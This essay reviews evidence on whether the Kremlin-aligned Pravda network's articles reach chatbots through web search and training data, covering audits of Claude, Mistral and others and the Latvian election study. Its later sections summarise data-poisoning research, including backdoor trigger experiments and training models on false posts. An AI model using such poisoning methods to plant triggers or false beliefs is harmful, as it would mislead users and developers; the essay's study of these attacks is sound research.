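If data voids make chatbots repeat falsehoods, questions that target those voids should produce a high rate of repetition. In October 2026, GDI asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about claims that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets hardly cover. Each model gave 128 answers on contested or false claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70 percent of its answers and Mistral in 71 percent.

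Very different answers can count as repeating a claim. One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which according to GDI had not happened. Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and added that it could find no independent confirmation. That counts as repeating it, though it is about as good an answer as one could expect on a village that nobody else had written about. Mistral answered the same question eight times, with answers ranging from "no evidence" to an unqualified yes.

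Claude presented the claim as true in 28 percent of the answers that repeated one, and Mistral did so in 48 percent. That is about 20 percent of all 128 answers for Claude and 34 percent for Mistral, which are the better figures to compare with the 5 percent from Manchester and Bern. They are still several times higher, as the data-void explanation would predict. But GDI reported no matching set of questions on well-covered topics, so its audit can't show how much of the difference data voids caused. GDI also counted Kremlin-aligned sites in general, so its 70 percent figure is not specific to the Pravda network.

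GDI's other test suggests that blocking sites may not solve the problem. It gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude and compared 34 pairs of answers, with and without the list. The sites appeared in the search results for 30 of the 34 answers without the list and for one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to rule out an effect, but the result fits Sadeghi and Blachez's warning that the same falsehoods are available on other sites.

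GDI also noticed that Claude searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations. Audits that count links will therefore miss some of what a chatbot has retrieved.

### The Latvian election

The largest audit, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), complicates both explanations. It was carried out for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, and covered 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search tool and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above search results). Of the answers in Russian, 34.6 percent cited sources that hostile states own or influence, compared with 9.8 percent of those in English and 4.0 percent of those in Latvian.

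The Pravda network accounted for 1 percent of those hostile citations, while openly Russian state media and institutions dominated them. If the aim was to get the network's pages into chatbots' answers, it was far less successful than those outlets. But the hostile sources also appeared most often on well-documented topics, where the data-void explanation would predict the fewest.

Language fits the pattern better than either. A search in Russian finds Russian state media because they publish so much of what exists in Russian, and the chatbot passes on what the search finds. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found a similar effect during Sweden's 2026 election, when 20.9 percent of Russian-language answers cited such sources. They think Latvia's own Russian-language media environment made the effect stronger in Latvia. The data-void explanation could still partly hold, since a topic may be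 well documented in Latvian and poorly in Russian. But the term would then cover a whole language in which state outlets are prominent, rather than a subject that no reliable outlet covers.

Citations of hostile sources did not increase before the vote. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues took this as a sign that the citations resulted from the chatbots' choice of sources rather than coordinated interference. The lack of an increase is evidence against a campaign timed for the election, but it is little evidence against interference by a network that publishes automatically all year round.

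These answers were also generally factual, though they rarely identified the sources as state-affiliated. For example, a voter who asks in Russian when the polls close might get a correct answer with a link to TASS. The 34.6 percent is therefore not a rate of disinformation and can't be compared directly with NewsGuard's 33 percent.

The 1 percent figure may understate the network's role in western languages. A Russian speaker's search can find TASS itself, so a copy adds little. The copies should matter more where the originals are blocked or untranslated. There is some evidence that chatbots use the copies in Latvia. Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025) records an answer for which Grok listed one Pravda article and two from Sputnik, and Claude listed two from Pravda. Chatbots also cite Russian sources when asked in other languages. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) asked ChatGPT, Gemini,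 Grok and DeepSeek about the invasion of Ukraine in English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. Almost one-fifth of the answers cited sources that ISD attributed to the Russian state, and questions biased in Russia's favour drew more of these citations.

### What each percentage counts

| Audit | Questions | Languages | Headline figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 15 false claims from the network, each in neutral, leading and malign form | English in the published examples | 33% of 450 answers repeated the claim |
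| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 yes-or-no questions, ten of them on narrow claims | English | 5% of 416 answers supported the claim |
| GDI | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage | English in the published examples | About 70% of 128 answers from each of two models repeated the claim, with or without a caveat |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | Latvia's 2026 election | Latvian, Russian and English | 1% of citations of hostile-state sources went to Pravda |

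A single chatbot could produce all four figures. It might answer 95 of 100 plain questions about the war correctly and still write propaganda on request often enough to fail a third of a test like NewsGuard's. When asked about villages that only the Russian defence ministry had mentioned, it would repeat the ministry's version most of the time, sometimes with a warning. If it answered 1,000 questions in Russian about the Latvian election and cited hostile-state sources at the rate found in Riga, 346 answers would cite one. If each of those answers contained two such links, and Pravda's share were the same in Russian as overall, about seven of the 692 links would lead to Pravda.

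These findings don't show how likely an ordinary user is to come across one of the network's claims, because that depends on what people ask. Alyukov and colleagues think the chance is small, since a user would have to ask a very specific question about a poorly covered subject and the chatbot's safeguards would then have to fail. The Armenian audit suggests that it can happen more easily than that. A curious voter might well ask its neutral question about whether internationally known artists had criticised the prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, and the chatbots wrongly said yes in 11 of 24 answers. Only the AI companies can know how many voters asked it, and Alyukov and colleagues have called on them to publish aggregated data on how people use their chatbots.

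## Whether the articles reach training data and change models

The audits reveal little about training because most of the audited chatbots could search the web. The network can change a model itself only if a crawler saves its articles, the developer keeps them when cleaning the data, and training on them alters the model's answers. There is good evidence that a crawler has saved some of the articles, but very little about whether developers kept them. Experiments with other material show that propaganda and false claims in training data can alter a model's answers.

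### What Common Crawl has saved

DFRLab's April 2026 study found that the Common Crawl archive held 37 pages from the network's main English site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab suspects that the crawler had begun to rate the site as more valuable. According to the Mozilla Foundation, Common Crawl gives priority to domains that other sites often link to, and the process is almost entirely automated. Researchers and journalists who linked to the network to expose it may therefore have contributed to the increase in archived pages.

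The starting figure casts doubt on the earliest warnings. Common Crawl held only those 37 English pages three months before the American Sunlight Project suggested that the network was flooding training data, so the chatbots that NewsGuard tested in March 2025 can't have learned much from the English site through this archive. But DFRLab's count seems to cover only the site's current address, so it may miss pages saved under an earlier one. The chatbots could also have learned from the site through AI companies' own crawlers, which some companies run.

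Even 40,000 pages are a small part of the site. Nelly P. counts 2.4 million articles on it by late October 2026, which would put the saved share at 1.7 percent, though the two counts are almost a year apart. If the site grew at the same rate as the whole network, it had about 1.5 million articles in November 2025, and Common Crawl had saved just under 3 percent of them. Each monthly crawl adds roughly two billion pages to the archive.

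Russian state outlets are much better represented in training data than the Pravda network. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched for state media in FineWeb, a collection of training text filtered from Common Crawl. The English part contained 8.26 million pages from Russian state outlets, about 200 times the number of Pravda pages that DFRLab found.

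That ratio exaggerates the difference. The FineWeb figure covers twelve years, from mid-2013 to mid-2025, whereas Common Crawl saved nearly all the Pravda pages in a single year. Averaged over the period, Russian state media supplied almost 700,000 pages a year, or 17 times the network's 40,000. FineWeb also removes duplicates only within each crawl, so an article saved in five crawls counts five times. Li and colleagues calculate that removing duplicates across all crawls would cut their total for all countries from 118 million articles to 58 million. On the other hand, the FineWeb figure counts only pages that passed filtering, while the Pravda pages had not yet been filtered. The network is probably a noticeable but minor addition to the Russian state material that English-language models already learn from.

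### Whether the pages survive filtering

Common Crawl deliberately leaves most filtering to the people who use its data. It keeps hate speech, for example, because some researchers want to study it. DFRLab tested what had got through Meta's filters by using Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model that continues whatever text it receives. The researchers entered the opening sentence of a known article and checked whether the model produced the rest. A model that can do this at length has almost certainly seen the text in training, usually many times.

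The model's training data ended in December 2023, before the network had published most of its articles, so DFRLab could not test it on Pravda and used other propaganda instead. The model reproduced a January 2023 RT article about American biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times that year. The model also reproduced most of a press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN advertising a documentary about the Iraq War. But it could not reproduce anything from a news site belonging to Doppelgänger, the covert Russian campaign, although Common Crawl had saved nearly 10,000 of that site's pages.

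DFRLab concluded from the Doppelgänger result that an archived page doesn't necessarily reach a model. That is true, but the test can't show whether these pages did. Meta's filters may have removed them, or the model may have seen each one only once or twice and not memorised it. Ten thousand different pages saved once each would be harder to detect with this test than one article saved 17 times.

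DFRLab also tested Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that spread state media under other names. Many of its websites load their text with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's crawler does not run, so their pages are empty in the archive. The Pravda network's plain pages don't depend on JavaScript, so the crawler can capture their text.

DFRLab wrote that training data "has already been compromised". If this means that at least one large model learned from Russian state propaganda, the RT article is good evidence. The statement is unproven for the Pravda network. DFRLab acknowledges that Meta filters its data and that the model is about two generations old. A direct test would use a large base model with more recent training data and, ideally, the network's machine translations, since the originals also appear elsewhere.

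### Filters and their gaps

At least one developer has deliberately excluded the network from its training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Latvian company Tilde prepared data for a model covering 34 European languages. Tilde discarded every page from sites on several blocklists, including Pravda network sites. When it still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text, it sorted that text into 200 topics by vocabulary and dropped the topics concerned with geopolitics, history, war and LGBT issues. This removed about 5 percent of the Russian documents.

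The second filter is crude, since it discards an independent Russian journalist's report on the war along with the official version. Bergmanis and colleagues defend it by arguing that Russian law punishes dissent on these subjects, so the surviving text is one-sided. They haven't tested the finished model for political bias, so the effect of the filtering is unknown. The early reports also influenced their justification, which cites NewsGuard's audit and repeats the mistaken figure of 3.6 million articles for 2024.

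Researchers publish lists of the network's addresses, so blocking it is fairly easy, but removing the narratives it spreads is much harder. For *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) collected search results in nine languages for queries about twenty pro-Kremlin narratives, such as the claim that sanctions mainly hurt Europe. Trained readers judged 2,183 of the pages and found that 388 supported the narrative in question. A blocklist compiled from four public sources caught only 35 percent of those. Of the 251 pages it missed, 69 percent were on the sites of mainstream news outlets, governments, international organisations or fact-checkers.

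One of the missed pages was a commentary in the German daily *taz* arguing that sanctions had rebounded on Europe. Few developers would want to delete such an article, so the blocklist's low catch rate is not necessarily a failure. The pages also came from search engines in January 2024 rather than from a training dataset. Language models that read each page did better than the blocklist. The best, GPT-5.4, found 69 percent of the supporting pages, but more than a quarter of the pages it flagged were false alarms.

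Pravda network articles may also reach training data indirectly, through Wikipedia. DFRLab and CheckFirst found 1,907 links to the network across 44 language versions, but only 133 were in English, 28 in French and 19 in German. They did not check how many of the links supported a false statement, and many probably didn't. The affected Ukrainian pages, for instance, often documented Russian military losses, which the Kremlin has little reason to publicize. The links may matter more in Bashkir and Tatar, minority languages of Russia with 28 and 25 links, because Wikipedia is likely to be a larger part of the text available in them.

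### How many documents it takes

DFRLab's case that small quantities are dangerous relies on an experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes from scratch on data that included documents pairing a trigger phrase with random text. With 250 of these documents, every model produced gibberish after the phrase and behaved normally without it. One hundred documents were not enough. The number needed did not rise with model size, and 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text.

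DFRLab said the study showed that 250 documents can compromise the answers of "even very large" models. The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), while the Llama model in DFRLab's own test has 405 billion. Anthropic says in its summary that it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or more complex behaviour.

The behaviour is also very different from giving a false account of events. A made-up trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the training data, so the model learns about it only from the planted documents, whereas a false story about the war competes with everything else in the data on the same subject. Souly and colleagues got a similar result with a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, but ordinary users would never type that trigger either.

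False text seems to change a model much less when true statements compete with it. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) gave small models additional training on 52 simple facts and varied how much of the text was false. When a tenth of it was false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9 percent of the time. The rate rose to 27 to 33 percent when half was false, and above 55 percent when at least nine-tenths was. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), models typically needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents before they accepted a single invented fact, and more if the fact was implausible.

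Neither result rules out propaganda by this route. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) found that planted text could bias a model's comparisons of products and facts for any user, without a trigger, and that the bias survived the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In the experiment closest to the Pravda case, *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) started from real Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. The researchers trained versions of Qwen3.5 on the false posts, corrected posts or unrelated text, then asked each for summaries and briefings about the fires.

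In 15 of 36 answers, models trained on the false posts said there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 after training on the corrected posts and 1 after the unrelated text. Thirteen of those 15 answers were to prompts that didn't mention arson. The models often failed to reproduce the number but still repeated the story. Repeating a false story is much closer to what people fear from the Pravda network than producing gibberish is. However, the false passages made up 1.76 percent of the text in a brief period of additional training, a far higher concentration than the network could achieve in a normal training run.

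These experiments suggest that the network has the best chance of influencing a model on subjects that hardly anyone else covers, the same data voids that affect search. A theme that Russian media repeat for years, such as the biological laboratories, might well reach thousands of documents, unlike a one-off invention, but most of them would come from RT, TASS and other established outlets. The experiments are only a rough guide, because they mostly added false text after a model's main training.

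DFRLab also argues that the only way to remove harmful content from a model is to retrain it from scratch. This claim seems too pessimistic, because Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching behaviour. But repair may be incomplete. Tian and Rizoiu taught models false capital cities and then corrected them. The models gave the right capital again when asked directly, but the errors persisted in a guessing game that depended on the same fact.

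### What Chinese state media did to models

The best evidence that government propaganda affects commercial models through training is about China. Waight, Yang and colleagues combined six studies in *State media control influences large language models* (2026). They began with about 730,000 articles that the Chinese authorities had scripted for newspapers or distributed through an official study app. In CulturaX, an open dataset made largely from Common Crawl, they found 3.1 million Chinese documents that shared long passages with those articles. That was 1.64 percent of the Chinese text and 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24 percent.

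The researchers then gave commercial models the first ten words of distinctive phrases from the official articles. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases correctly, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the wider Chinese web. Their developers had therefore probably trained them on the material.

To measure the effect of the scripted articles, the researchers trained an open model, Llama 2 13B, further on them. After 6,400 articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects had a weaker effect, and random Chinese web pages had the weakest. The original model answered yes when asked whether China was an autocracy, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, it answered that China was a democratic country.

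Commercial models showed the pattern expected from such training. Nine assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same political questions in Chinese and English without knowing which was which, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75 percent of the time. For questions that weren't about China, the figure was about 50 percent. The difference also appeared with questions from real users.

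The last study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of their main language's speakers. Where governments tightly control the media, models were more favourable to them when asked in the local language than in English. In countries with a freer press, there was little difference or a slight one in the other direction. This comparison is only a correlation, and neither China nor Russia is among the 37. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that none of the six studies is decisive alone and that they can't reproduce how companies train their models.

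Some of this applies to the Pravda network, which only copies existing text. Only 12 percent of the matching documents in CulturaX came from a known government or news site, so official text can reach training data through copies on other websites. The model also became more favourable to the government without anyone planting a trigger or attacking its developer.

The amounts of text involved are very different, however. Waight and colleagues expect the influence to be strongest when an institution produces a lot of text, words its main ideas consistently, and uses a language that is scarce in training data and mostly confined to one country. The network's copies may be consistent, but English is the most common language in training data. The network's 40,000 saved pages outnumber the 6,400 articles in the Llama experiment, but that model had seen little Chinese before, whereas the English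 part of FineWeb contains more than 15 trillion tokens. The Chinese studies also measured how favourable the answers were, not whether a model repeats a specific false claim.

China's government can also censor competing accounts, whereas a web developer in Crimea can't delete western reporting. But publishers are removing some of that reporting from the archives. Li and colleagues found that outlets under government editorial control supplied 39 percent of the English state-media pages in 2013 and 93 percent in 2025. They attribute the latest jump mainly to independent public broadcasters blocking crawlers. State media of all kinds still made up less than 1 percent of each English crawl.

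Smaller languages are more exposed. State outlets supply 7.8 percent of the Belarusian pages and 17.8 percent of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb's multilingual collection. A few thousand machine-translated articles could matter more in these languages than 40,000 do in English, but DFRLab's published count covers only the English site.
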